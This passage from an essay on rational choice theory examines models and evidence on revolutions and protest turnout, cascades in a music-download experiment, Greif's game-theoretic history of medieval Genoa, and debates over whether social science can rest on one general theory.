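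He also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once people stop hiding their complaints, historians have plenty of causes to choose from, and they favour large ones because a revolution is a large event. Marxist accounts of 1917 dwell on the strikes of the preceding decade, although there had been far more strikes in the decade before that. Iran's oil revenues fell in the late 1970s, but economic shocks also hurt people in Turkey, Brazil and India, where no revolution followed. People have chosen among the causes of 1989 in a similar way. The New York Review of Books observes that Poles and Catholics like to credit the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians point to the Hungarian communists who opened their border to fleeing East Germans.

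### What the marchers in Leipzig said

Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which came in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, and proposed a different reason why one march leads to another. Kuran's theory is that a bigger crowd makes it safer and more rewarding to join, while Lohmann argues that people also learn from the crowd how bad the regime is. They learn more from a large turnout by people known to hold moderate views than from one by habitual protesters, who would march whatever they knew about the regime. She argues that the demonstrations faded once the public had learned what it could from them. Kuran's theory explains this decline less directly, though people can stop marching without changing the side they support.

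For *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, the German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 residents of Leipzig about their reasons about a year after the marches, along with 209 members of opposition groups. *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* (Opp and Gern 1993) reports that discontent had a major effect on participation among people who thought they personally could make a difference. Expected punishment had no effect on participation. Opposition groups had little influence on the wider population, and most of the encouragement to take part came from friends.

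Huge crowds could form without anyone organising them because the church of St Nicholas held prayers for peace every Monday at five. A discontented person therefore knew where and when she would find others like her, and she could bring friends she trusted.

The survey conflicts with Kuran's theory at two points. People in his model ignore their own influence on the outcome, whereas in Leipzig it seems to have mattered a great deal. His model also makes fear of punishment one of the main reasons for staying at home. This second conflict may be less serious than it looks, because if nearly everyone in Leipzig expected about the same punishment, fear could have kept the whole city quiet for years without explaining why some residents marched and others didn't.

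Opp thinks the marchers overestimated their influence, which would solve the free-rider problem. Lohmann objects that the survey can't show this. By late 1990 the respondents knew the protests had succeeded, and she doubts they would have given the same answers if the regime had survived. Their participation may also have mattered a little, in which case saying that it mattered would not be an overestimate.

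She illustrates this with ten people who can overthrow a regime if at least three of them revolt. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of taking part somewhere between 0 and 1. A person's participation matters only if exactly two of the other nine join. If everyone joins when her cost is below *c*, each of the others joins with probability *c*, and the chance that exactly two do so is 36*c*²(1 − *c*)⁷. In equilibrium, someone whose cost is exactly *c* must be indifferent, so

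36*c*²(1 − *c*)⁷ = *c*

This has three relevant solutions. At *c* = 0 nobody revolts, at *c* = 0.036 the revolt almost never succeeds, and at *c* = 0.282 it succeeds about 57 per cent of the time. Nobody in the model misjudges anything, so protest does not require misjudgement. Misjudgement also does not always increase protest. If people overestimate their influence by a tenth, the highest solution rises only to 0.297 and the middle one falls.

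Lohmann's argument holds for ten people, but Leipzig had over half a million, and she concedes that game theory has trouble explaining crowds of that size. Lohmann (1993) had shown that self-interested people may protest if a political leader treats the size of the crowd as information. Each marcher then has some influence even when no exact number of protesters is needed, but that influence must still be very small in a crowd of hundreds of thousands. Opp replied that his survey reveals much more about the marchers' actual attitudes than her model, which he considered unrealistic. The exchange did little to resolve the puzzle, because her model fits small groups and his evidence about a large one comes from people who already knew the outcome.

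Even the size of the crowds is uncertain. Histories usually put the march of 9 October, which many regard as the turning point, at 70,000 participants. In the survey, 320 of the 1,225 people who answered the question (26 per cent) said they had been there, but 70,000 people would have been at most 16 per cent of the city's residents aged 15 and over. In *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, Opp (2012) describes how he and a colleague used photographs to find where people had stood and then measured the area, which came to 41,500 square metres. At three or four people per square metre, it would have held between 124,500 and 166,000 people.

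Opp also learned where the lower figure came from. Journalists had telephoned an office at the church to ask how many people were marching. One of the four activists there said 50,000 and another said 90,000, so they agreed on 70,000. On later Mondays a contact in Berlin told them there had to be more people than the week before, and they gave him a higher number.

Published crowd figures matter for any theory in which people respond to the size of the crowd, because most people can respond only to the size they hear about. The reports may have slowed the movement at first by giving half the crowd's actual size, and then helped it by showing growth every week. Their inaccuracy also makes it risky to test such theories by fitting them to the published figures.

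### A bigger march keeps some people at home

In both Kuran's and Lohmann's accounts of the great demonstrations, protest encourages more protest, and many later models assume this. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019) with more than 1,200 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Every year on 1 July, supporters of democracy in Hong Kong marched against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. In 2003 about half a million people took part, and the government withdrew a security law.

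A week before the 2016 march, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed how many of their fellow students planned to go and how many actually would. Accurate guesses earned money. The day before the march, Cantoni and colleagues told a randomly chosen group the true share who planned to go, and asked again how many they expected to go. After the march, all the students reported whether they had gone.

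The same news led students who had guessed too low to expect a bigger march and those who had guessed too high to expect a smaller one. Cantoni and colleagues analysed the two groups separately because an average over everyone could have hidden the effect. Students who now expected a bigger march became less likely to go, and those who expected a smaller one became more likely to go. Both effects were statistically significant.

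Students might have lied about attending. To check how honest they were about politics, the researchers gave them lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody could identify an individual's view on a sensitive item. The answers suggested that students were willing to answer truthfully. Other likely errors would have pushed the result the other way. For instance, if the news had made the movement seem more worthwhile or had sounded like an endorsement, students who learned that more people were going should have become keener to go themselves.

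Lohmann's example of ten people shows how a rational person could react like this. If each of the others joins with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance that exactly two join, which would make the tenth person's participation decisive, is about 6 per cent. It rises to 30 per cent when each joins with a probability of 20 per cent, then falls to 7 per cent when that probability reaches 50 per cent. A growing crowd therefore encourages people to join while success is in doubt, but discourages them once it looks likely without them. Cantoni and colleagues found some evidence of this motive, since more public-spirited students were more likely to march. They also suggest two other motives. Students thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown, and going to a small march is a stronger sign of commitment.

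The result doesn't refute Kuran. Hong Kong's march was an annual event in a city that still protected the right to assemble, whereas in Leipzig in October 1989 people feared that the police would break up the march by force. Cantoni and colleagues expect crowds to attract more people in a single confrontation that ends in either the ruler's fall or the movement's defeat. But rational choice theory is then consistent with either reaction, and researchers have to measure which one occurs in a given place.

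The effect of expected turnout can even differ between movements in one country. ECONtribute, a German research centre, describes a field study in which supporters of a left-wing movement became more willing to attend their own rally when they expected it to be bigger, while supporters of a right-wing movement became less willing. The size of the counter-demonstration did not affect people's willingness to attend.

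Cantoni's team, joined by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, later ran an experiment in Hong Kong on why people keep protesting. They paid some students to attend the 2017 march and help count the crowd. These students were more likely to march again in 2018 without payment, but only if enough students in the same subject and year had also received the offer in 2017. So a large number of strangers may make someone think she isn't needed, but having marched with a few classmates makes her more likely to return. Opp and Gern found something similar about friends in Leipzig.

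### Eight copies of one market

Nobody can rerun 1989 to see how often the Berlin Wall would have stayed up, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a way to rerun something simpler. In their experiment, published in 2006, 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured each song's appeal without the influence of other people's choices. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these participants into eight separate worlds, each of which began with no downloads and counted only its own. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the most popular at the top.

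The hits differed considerably between worlds. *Lockdown*, by the band 52metro, came 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about an even chance of finishing in a world's top five. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere.

Showing people the download counts made the most popular songs more popular and success harder to predict, and both effects were stronger when the songs were listed in order of popularity. Because each world had the same songs and a random sample of the same population, the differences between worlds must have come from accidents among the first few choices, which later participants saw and followed.

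### Following others for good reasons

In 1992 Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that perfectly rational people can behave in this way, in what they called an informational cascade. So even if people seem to be copying one another instead of consulting their own tastes, that is not necessarily evidence against rational choice.

Suppose people take turns choosing between two songs, one of which is better. Each person has a quick first impression that is right two times out of three, and sees what the people before her chose but not what they thought. The first person follows her impression. The second does too, because if her impression contradicts the first person's, the evidence is evenly balanced and she may as well trust herself. If both chose song A, the third person has two impressions in its favour and at most one against it. The odds are at least two to one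 that A is better, so she chooses it whatever her own impression was. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third person's choice and is in the same position, so she chooses A too, as does everyone after her.

The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two start afresh. The chance that the crowd ends up with the worse song is therefore

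(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

On average, the worse song would become a hit in one or two of eight such worlds, even though nobody had made a mistake in reasoning. If people had revealed their impressions as well as their choices, a large crowd would almost certainly have found the better song.

A later analysis of the music experiment, by Coco Krumme and three colleagues, partly supports this explanation. The download counts affected which songs people listened to, but once they had listened, a song's popularity made little difference to whether they downloaded it. Sensible people would use the counts this way if they did not have time to hear all 48 songs. But people who clicked on the top of the list out of laziness, or because they liked to be in fashion, would also help to create hits.

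In laboratory experiments on cascades, people follow others less often than is rational. The economist Georg Weizsäcker combined 13 of these experiments and found that participants abandoned their own information, on average, only when the odds against it were about two to one. They should have done so as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right.

### Explaining an accident

In these models, rational people who watch one another can turn an insult by a policeman, or two lucky downloads, into a completely different result for everyone. Rational choice theory can therefore explain why outcomes are contingent, with ordinary assumptions about individuals. This answers critics who regard accidents as evidence against the theory.

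The rational choice explanation of the revolutions does not predict which outcome will occur. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, models how a violent vanguard might convince the public that opposition is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly won't, and people are equally rational in both. If East Germans had stayed at home in 1989, a theorist could have explained that just as well as the marches.

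Rationality may not be essential to these explanations either. The ten people in Kuran's example behave the same way whether their thresholds come from weighing rewards against honesty or from habit, courage or a wish to conform. How their actions combine explains most of the outcome, as it did with the shoppers who chose at random. Kuran's theory of choice adds a reason why thresholds change, for example when a government relaxes its control, and that part could turn out to be wrong.

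A defender can also say that the theory, like a theory of dice, predicts a distribution of outcomes rather than one. Salganik, Dodds and Watts could test such predictions because they had eight worlds and could add more. Researchers studying revolutions have no comparable set of cases. Six communist governments fell in Eastern Europe in 1989, but the people who brought them down were watching one another's protests, so the six cases provide much less evidence than six independent ones would.

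## Medieval Genoa and the dispute over history

Historians usually have a single case and cannot rerun it. In *Analytic Narratives Revisited*, Bates, Greif and colleagues (2000) recall a common view that rational choice theorists should study behaviour they can count or situations that recur, and avoid big events. Their book *Analytic Narratives* (1998) challenged this view. Five economists and political scientists each combined a historical narrative with a model, on subjects including military conscription and the American Civil War. In the first chapter, the economic historian Avner Greif writes about Genoa, where the leading clans lived in peace for decades, fought two civil wars between 1164 and 1194, and then made peace under a ruler hired from another city.

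### Why a richer city was harder to keep at peace

Genoa had no government of its own until shortly after 1096, when its people formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the ships and soldiers the commune needed. The clans could make money from piracy or trade. Rulers around the Mediterranean gave trading privileges, such as lower customs duties and their own quarter in a port, to cities whose navies they feared or wanted as allies. Genoa gained many privileges only when both clans cooperated.

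Greif restates his explanation in a later account, *Building a State*. The players in his first game are the two clans. In each period they decide whether to go raiding together, how much to spend on arms and whether to attack each other. If neither attacks, each receives its share of the city's income. If one attacks, the winner takes all future income from privileges, the loser gets nothing, and joint piracy ends. If we ignore the cost of the fighting and the difference between present and future income, a clan keeps the peace as long as

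λ(I + R) − m ≥ sV

Here λ is its share, I is the income from privileges, R is the income from piracy, m is what it spends on arms, s is its chance of winning a war, and V is what control of the city would be worth.

Suppose the clans share everything equally. Privileges bring in 100 a year and piracy 40. Each clan spends 10 on arms, and an attacker has an even chance of winning. Peace gives each clan 70 − 10 = 60, while an attack is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so nobody attacks.

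If the clans acquire more privileges, they can't raid the ports that granted them, so privileges bring in 150 and piracy only 10. The city is richer, but an attack is now worth 75 and peace only 70. To deter attacks, each clan must build better fortifications, which cost 25 and cut an attacker's chance of winning to a third. An attack is then worth 50 and peace 80 − 25 = 55. Peace holds, but both clans are worse off than they were with fewer privileges, so they would rather not have the new ones. Greif thinks this is why Genoa's trade developed so slowly before 1154.

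An outside enemy makes seizing the city less attractive, because the winning clan would have to face him alone. If that reduces the value of control from 150 to 120, an attack with an even chance is worth 60, less than the 70 from peace. This holds even with the original arms, so the clans can acquire privileges without provoking an attack. In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps to reimpose his rule on northern Italy, and the clans began to cooperate. In 1164 civil war broke out again in Germany and the threat receded. Control of Genoa was now worth much more, and the clans went to war the same year.

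The clans might have avoided war by agreeing on a new division of the income. But a larger share for the clan tempted to attack would also have paid for more soldiers, leaving it with less to gain from attacking but a better chance of winning. The clans also could not return to piracy, because ordinary Genoese profited from trade and would have sided against any clan that proposed giving it up.

### A ruler too weak to take over

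In 1194 another emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoa's help in conquering Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute and threatened to set up a rival commune. The emperor's agent then proposed putting the city under a podestà, an outsider who served as military leader, judge and administrator, usually for a year. Both clans agreed. When the first podestà died during the Sicilian campaign, the Genoese chose his successor without asking the emperor.

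Some historians think the podestà was just a professional administrator and that the benefits of cooperation kept the peace, but those same benefits had not kept the peace under the consuls. Others credit his soldiers, but that doesn't explain why he didn't make himself dictator. Greif tries to solve both problems with a second game, in which the podestà is a third player.

Suppose that control of Genoa is worth 100 to a clan, and its share in peacetime is worth 40. Anyone who fights loses 10, and a clan that attacks and fails gains nothing. One clan has become stronger and would beat the other 70 per cent of the time. Attacking is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to it, more than the 40 it gets in peacetime, so it attacks. If the podestà, the city's paid governor, joins the weaker clan, the attacker's chance drops to 40 per cent and attacking is worth only 30, so it keeps the peace.

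This works only if the weaker clan and the podestà would both fight. The podestà will help the weaker clan only if it defends itself. The weaker clan therefore expects 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 14 from fighting and nothing from giving in. The podestà expects 0.6 × 20 − 10 = 2 from fighting, slightly more than he would get by standing aside and losing his job.

The podestà might still take a bribe from the attacking clan. But once the clan had won, it would pay him only what he could get by turning his soldiers against it. If he had a 10 per cent chance of beating the clan, his expected gain from fighting it would be 0.1 × 60 − 10 = −4, so it could safely pay him nothing, and he knows this in advance. If his chance were 60 per cent, he could extract 26, more than his pay, and he would join the attack. The podestà therefore has to be strong enough to decide a war between the clans but too weak to make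 the winner pay a bribe.

### Consuls, towers and soldiers

Greif tests the first game against the lists of consuls. In the model, a clan that already profits from privileges has little reason to help acquire more, because it would have to spend more on arms. After the First Crusade, members of the Maneciano clan governed Genoa's possessions in the eastern Mediterranean and gradually made them their own. The clan held more consulships than any other until 1122 and then almost abandoned the office. The Carmadinos took their place and looked for privileges in Spain. In 1154 the two clans served together for the first time in 49 years, and by 1162 Genoa had privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean.

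Pisa had at most 60 per cent of Genoa's population, yet by 1154 it had privileges from Byzantium to Spain. A single clan, the Visconti, held 65 per cent of Pisa's known leadership posts, so there was no balance of power between clans for new wealth to upset. In Genoa, the clans were building towers and fortified enclaves by 1143, in the middle of a long peace, which makes sense if each was deterring the other.

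The evidence is good for a medieval city, though some of it is thin. Greif reports, for example, that Genoa's long-distance trade grew after 1155 to a peak of fourteen times its level that year. The figure comes from the only notary's register to survive from the period, and the increase may just reflect that notary gaining clients.

The evidence for the second game is weaker. The podestà and his close relatives could not marry, buy property or do business in Genoa. At the end of his term, auditors examined his conduct for fifteen days, and then he and his soldiers had to leave. These rules would have made it harder for him to collude with a clan, but a city that only wanted an honest administrator might have adopted the same ones. Pisa also had a podestà from 1190, and within a decade its dominant clan controlled the office, so the institution didn't always exist to balance clans. The model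 also requires the podestà's force to be neither too large nor too small, but Greif's description of it as neither negligible nor considerable is too vague to test the requirement well.

The system lasted until 1339, despite some interruptions, and trade grew about twice as fast in its first two decades as in the previous three. But the clans kept arming themselves and teaching their members to take revenge. Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars in the two centuries after the system collapsed.

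### Many ways to get along

Even if Greif's models are right, they show only that peace was an equilibrium, and repeated games usually have many equilibria. Suppose two clans, A and B, meet every year and each either cooperates or cheats. The first number in each pair is clan A's payoff and the second is clan B's.

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

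If they met only once, both would cheat. But suppose they expect to meet for ever, and each values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's. Each cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats every year from then on. A clan that cheats gets 5 once and 1 a year afterwards, so it is better off cooperating, or at least no worse off, if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

This holds whenever δ is at least a half. When δ is 0.9, cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is cheating every year, because neither clan gains by being the only one to cooperate. In a third equilibrium, clan A cheats every second year and clan B tolerates it, because B averages about 1.5 a year this way and would get only 1 if it retaliated and the arrangement broke down.

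The folk theorem generalises this result. If the players are patient enough, almost any division of the possible gains can be an equilibrium, as long as each player's average payoff is higher than the lowest the others could force on her. In this game that minimum is 1. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it.

Greif acknowledges that his first game has many peaceful equilibria, which divide the gains differently. Balme (2002), in *Au-delà du choix rationnel*, thinks sociologists need not worry about this, but economists who hoped for a universal theory that makes precise predictions must give up that hope. That seems right about precise predictions, though the theory still rules out some outcomes, such as a lasting arrangement that leaves a clan worse off than open hostility would.

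To explain why one equilibrium occurred rather than another, a historian has to find out what people expected of each other and where those expectations came from. In Genoa they came partly from feudal culture, in which a nobleman could respectably use force to make himself an independent lord. Each clan therefore had good reason to expect the other to fight.

Earlier events also mattered, as comparing 1154 with 1194 shows. In both years an emperor put pressure on Genoa, which in the model makes cooperation easier. The clans cooperated under the consuls in 1154, but in 1194 the Carmadinos would not cooperate until the city had a new kind of government. Greif suggests that they remembered 1164, when cooperation had collapsed as soon as the threat receded. By 1194 there were also more examples to copy. Italian cities had tried rule by a single administrator even before 1154, but by the 1190s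 many had appointed podestàs, and Henry VI was using outsiders in the post. A rational choice theorist can include these memories and ideas among the players' beliefs, but she has to get them from the historical record.

### Elster's review

The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster attacked the book at length in *Rational Choice History*, an article published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2000. Balme calls the attack vitriolic. Elster argued that the book's five authors were too ambitious. He objected to their treating groups as single actors, and he thought they had too little independent evidence that people had the motives, or reasoned in the way, that the models assumed.

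Members of a clan face the free-rider problem that Olson described, since each would like the clan to be strong but would rather leave the fighting to relatives. Greif accepts that it is sometimes important to explain what holds a group together, but he treats the clans as units for simplicity. He adds that the records rarely mention quarrels within them, though there were some. In 1144 Ugo Embriaco, whose family belonged to the Maneciano clan, had to swear not to commit hostile acts against Willielmus Embriaco. Still, a clan that shared property, towers and enemies is a more believable actor than some others in the book, such as the middle class in Levi's chapter on conscription. Part of Levi's explanation is that this class abandoned the traditional elites and allied itself with the workers.

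Elster's doubts about motives also apply to Genoa. According to the city's annals, the civil discord arose from the "mutual envy of the many men who greatly wished to hold office", whereas the clans in Greif's model want income. The two motives are compatible, since office brought income. Greif also notes that his results become stronger if clans enjoy power for its own sake. But envy and revenge can make people fight even when they expect to lose from it, and a model of deterrence does not allow for that.

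Studying individuals instead of groups solves only one of these problems. In *What Are Analytic Narratives?*, Mongin (2016) describes his own model of the Waterloo campaign, with Napoleon and the Prussian commander Blücher as the players. Napoleon defeated the Prussians two days before the battle, and the next day he sent a large detachment after them under Marshal Grouchy. Napoleon badly needed those men at Waterloo. In Mongin's model, sending them was the rational choice if their task was to stop the Prussians from joining Wellington. But the sources don't fully report Napoleon's orders, so nobody can be sure he intended this.

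The five authors replied in the same issue. They said they had started from historical problems and had not set out to vindicate a theory. They also argued that a formal model makes an explanation easier to criticise because its assumptions are explicit. Readers can ask whether the assumptions fit the known facts, whether the conclusions follow, whether other evidence supports them and whether a rival explanation does better.

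Greif's first game meets these standards fairly well because of the evidence from Pisa and the lists of consuls. But that evidence is about what the clans did, and Elster's question was how they reasoned. Mongin points out that even the link between the game and the clans' actions is loose, since moves such as "to challenge" and "to retaliate" don't correspond in any simple way to particular actions in Genoa. He thinks analytic narratives can usefully fill gaps that ordinary narratives leave, but observes that they have not uncovered any proper regularities, which he considers more embarrassing for economists and political scientists than for historians.

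Hedoin (2017) offers a defence of the approach that avoids the objection about groups. He argues that the models identify how institutions work, and that this cannot be reduced to the behaviour of individuals. He also defends giving importance to beliefs and intentions that researchers have to infer. If he is right, Greif may treat clans as players. But people who want rational choice theory as a single foundation usually hope to explain institutions by the choices of individuals, which Hedoin's view rules out.

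### Does history need a general theory?

Sociologists had been arguing about something similar since 1991, when Edgar Kiser and Michael Hechter published *The Role of General Theory in Comparative-Historical Sociology*. They complained that historical sociologists had turned away from general theory and relied too much on comparing cases and telling detailed stories. Many things happen before any revolution, and a list of them doesn't show which ones caused it. Kiser and Hechter argued that historians need a theory of how causes produce effects, and recommended rational choice theory.

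The sociologist Margaret Somers replied in 1998. As Daniel Little explains in *Peggy Somers' contribution to realism* (2014), she accepts that rational choice theory can contribute to historical sociology but rejects "theoretical monism", the idea that a single premise could explain a large and complex part of social life. She compares social theories to theories of the electron. People can know from its effects that something is real, even if they later replace their theory of it. Similarly, a historian can show that a state or a class affected events without first accepting one general theory of why people act. Somers wants researchers to study how relationships between people and institutions form and change, rather than assume that actors have fixed aims.

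Greif's own evidence gives her some support. His first game has only two clans, but he mentions in a note that a third family, the della Volta, helped them cooperate after 1154. It had married into both clans and stood between them until it joined the Carmadino side. Relationships also changed during the civil wars. One notary, working between 1155 and 1164, wrote 88 per cent of his overseas contracts in public places such as churches and markets. Another, in 1186, wrote 90 per cent of his in private places, mostly merchants' houses. The two notaries may just have had different habits, but the change is consistent with people having become afraid to meet their enemies. An account that began with two clans and their payoffs could easily leave out the marriages that had connected them and the feuds that later kept them apart.

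Kiser and Hechter answered in the same issue of the *American Journal of Sociology* that rational choice was not the only possible general theory, but that it was the most useful one available. A historian has to say why each event led to the next, and they argued that in doing so she relies on some general idea of how people behave, whether or not she states it. If she states it, others can test it. Kiser, for example, argued that early modern rulers tended to sell the right to collect taxes to private contractors where they could not supervise their own officials. A contractor who had paid in advance and kept what he collected had no reason to neglect the work. Researchers can check this claim in countries that Kiser did not study.

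The example is a good argument for general theories about particular kinds of problem, such as supervising people at a distance, but a much weaker argument for using one theory to guide all of historical sociology. Calhoun (1998), writing in the same symposium, complains that Kiser and Hechter mixed up arguments about the general principles of science, the role of theory in historical sociology, and the merits of rational choice. It helps to separate these arguments because historians may well need general ideas about causes, but they could take some of them from psychology or the study of social networks.

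### Honest agents around the Mediterranean

Greif had become known for his research on another group of medieval merchants, the Maghribi traders, and that research led to a dispute about what the records show. The Maghribis were Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in a storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant in Cairo who sent goods to an agent in Sicily could not see what they sold for, so the agent could report a low price and keep the difference.

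Greif argued that the traders prevented this by collective punishment. They hired one another as agents, exchanged news by letter and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member of the group. In Greif's account, a merchant would refuse to hire even a man who had never cheated him because an agent's honesty depends on the future income he stands to lose. An agent who could steal 30 dinars would stay honest if a good name would bring him work worth 40. A man with a bad name expects little work from anyone else, so he may have only 10 to lose. An employer would have to offer him at least 20 more to keep him honest, so it is cheaper to hire someone else.

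This reasoning depends on what merchants expect. If they believe that others will ignore an agent's past, a known cheat has as much to lose as anyone and costs no more to employ. Ignoring the past is then an equilibrium too. Greif thought that Genoa's merchants were in this second equilibrium and so came to rely more on formal contracts and courts. He attributed the difference between the two groups to culture, which shaped what each merchant expected of the others.

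One of Greif's main examples dates from about 1055, when Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi trader's money. Greif interprets a bitter letter from Abun as showing that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with the agent until he paid compensation.

In 2012 the economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in the *Economic History Review* that the letters do not show a coalition of this kind. They read the supposed cases of collective punishment as mostly quarrels between particular people. They also argued that the traders went to court, did business with outsiders and put pressure on partners one at a time, much as European merchants did. Greif replied in the same journal that Edwards and Ogilvie had misread the documents. He wrote that many of the legal cases they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade and that,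 by his own count of the documents, traders seldom took disputes with agents to court.

The letters can support both accounts partly because a successful threat leaves few traces. If every agent feared a boycott, few would cheat and the letters would mention few boycotts, just as they would if the traders had no such practice. Similarly, Greif's count shows that traders seldom sued their agents, but agents may have been honest because they knew they could be sued. The most useful evidence would be how merchants responded to accusations that didn't concern them, especially whether they kept hiring the accused man. Few letters report this, and historians disagree about how to read the ones that may. Rational choice theory can't settle the matter, because fear of a boycott and fear of a judge would both give an agent good reason to be honest.

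## What the cases share, and whether one foundation can hold them

The dispute over the Maghribi traders is about what agents expected, whereas in the cases of smokers and voters the problem was the theory of choice itself. Coleman's three steps help locate the difficulty in each of the seven cases. In the last column of the table, "down" is the step to what individuals want and believe, "across" is the step to their actions, and "up" is the step to the social outcome.

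| Case | What the theory explained | What researchers had to add | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Smokers cut down before an announced tax rise | How past smoking affects craving, and why smokers break their own plans | Across |
| Gambles | About 60 per cent of the predictable variation in one experiment | How people distort probabilities, and what they count as a loss | Across |
| Voting | Turnout falls when voting gets harder | Duty, and what the neighbours think | Across |
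| Sharing and cooperation games | People contribute more when contributions bring the group a higher return | Local norms about sharing, debt and revenge | Down |
| Market demand | Some combinations of prices and incomes that rational buyers could not produce | How incomes and tastes vary, and the rules of trading | Up |
| Revolutions | How a small change can start a mass protest, and why it surprises people | People's thresholds, and whether a crowd attracts or deters them | Up |
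| Medieval Genoa | Why greater wealth endangered the peace between the clans | What each clan expected of the other | Down |

Some of these entries are debatable. Voting belongs under "down" if the main puzzle is where people get their sense of duty. But the trouble occurs at all three steps however the cases are sorted, so no single repair would be enough. A better theory of choice, such as prospect theory, would help with the first three rows. It would do little for market demand, which can take almost any shape even when every buyer is perfectly rational, and it wouldn't explain why the Genoese clans expected to be attacked.

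The table can't show how often the theory succeeds, because it overrepresents hard cases. Economists and their critics have argued about addiction and voting for decades because these are hard for the theory to explain, while easy cases, such as drivers choosing the cheaper petrol station, attract little debate. The hard cases still matter for the universal claim, which has to hold for them too.

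Most of the successes in the second column concern a change, such as a tax rise or a city growing richer, which fits Grofman's argument about turnout. The theory is much worse at predicting levels, such as how many people vote or how much a whale hunter offers a stranger, and researchers nearly always had to measure them. A finance minister planning a cigarette tax may need only the direction and rough size of the change, but a foundation for all social explanation would have to account for levels as well.

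### Toasters and rent strikes

The American philosopher Daniel Little contrasts buying a toaster with joining a rent strike, in which tenants jointly withhold rent to pressure their landlord. Someone buying a toaster probably cares about how well it works and what it costs, so the toaster market behaves much as economists expect. A tenant may also consider what she will get out of the strike, but she has loyalties to the neighbours who have already joined, principles about fairness, and a sense of who she is. An angry speech may also change her mind. Buying shoes falls somewhere in between, because some people buy them for status or pay more for a pair made under decent conditions.

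Little thinks people deliberate in all these situations, and that maximising is a special case of deliberation that fits best when other motives are weak. Much of the table is consistent with this. Strangers in an auction behave roughly as rational choice theory predicts, whereas in Leipzig the encouragement to march came mostly from friends.

The contrast doesn't explain everything, however. Gambling in a laboratory involves even fewer loyalties than buying a toaster, yet people still break the rules of expected utility, so removing social motives evidently doesn't turn people into maximisers. The theory's success in predicting the toaster market isn't strong evidence about how buyers choose, either, since Becker's random shoppers would also buy less of a good when its price rose.

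Strong constraints help the theory more reliably than anonymity does, because they make people with different motives act in much the same way. Anna, for example, could not afford to park in the centre, whatever she felt about cars.

### No law of flea markets

Little thinks rational choice theory, together with the economics of individual markets, is the most thorough attempt anyone has made to unify the social sciences. In *The "dis"-unity of social science* he also calls the attempt "profoundly misguided". He gives most of his reasons in *Heterogeneity of the social*, and the argument of the two essays comes to this:

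1. Social events have several causes of different kinds. A revolution may need a drought, a harsh system of land tenure, a new ideology and a quarrel among the rulers, all at the same moment.
2. Social categories are mixed. Beijing, Geneva and Rio are all great cities, but they have different institutions, economies and populations.
3. Groups are mixed too. Kansans don't all think alike, and neither do urban evangelical Kansans.
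4. A single person acts from several motives, and these change over time.
5. Strong regularities hold only among things that are alike.
6. Social outcomes are contingent combinations of all these causes, groups and motives.

Therefore society has no general laws, and social scientists should expect a patchwork of theories, each covering some part of social life.

He pictures society as a large flea market. What is on sale on a given Saturday depends on the accidents that brought those particular sellers together. Patterns such as more used lawnmowers in spring and more family treasures in hard times need explaining, but they don't follow from any law of flea markets.

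The first four premises are hard to dispute, and the seven cases provide many more examples. But a rational choice theorist can accept nearly all of them, because under her theory people must choose in the same way but can want different things. Kuran's model of revolution, for example, works only because his ten people have different thresholds.

The fifth premise is false as it stands. Gas molecules move at many different speeds, yet the pressure of the gas obeys a simple law. In markets, too, Hildenbrand and Grandmont showed that differences between buyers can make total demand more orderly than any one buyer's demand. Regularities require that the differences average out or follow a stable pattern. Little could reply that differences between revolutions do neither. That is probably true, but he would have to argue it case by case.

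Nick, a reader of Little's essay, raised a useful worry about the sixth premise. Saying that causes combine suggests that their effects simply add up, but a cause may have different effects depending on which other causes are present. The experiments on punishment in public goods games support his point. This makes Little's conclusion more plausible but doesn't establish it, because the researchers could still predict the results of new experiments.

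Even if all six premises were true, someone could still object that nature looked just as varied before Newton showed that one law of gravitation governs things as different as a falling apple, the tides and the orbit of the moon. Little replies, in *What parts of the social world admit of explanation?*, that nature might have turned out to be less regular, and scientists had to discover that it wasn't. Nobody has made a comparable discovery about society. For example, the explanation of why Chicago rather than St. Louis became the great city of the middle of the continent involves railway investors, Michigan timber and some effective local politicians, but no law of cities.

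Little's argument is a fair reply to anyone who takes the unity of society for granted. It is a weaker reason to stop looking for a single foundation, since nobody had found a law of gravitation in 1600 either. His example of Chicago also doesn't fully support his conclusion. Physics has no law that gives the shape of the Norwegian coast either, and geologists explain that shape by a long series of particular events, but every one of those events obeyed the laws of physics.

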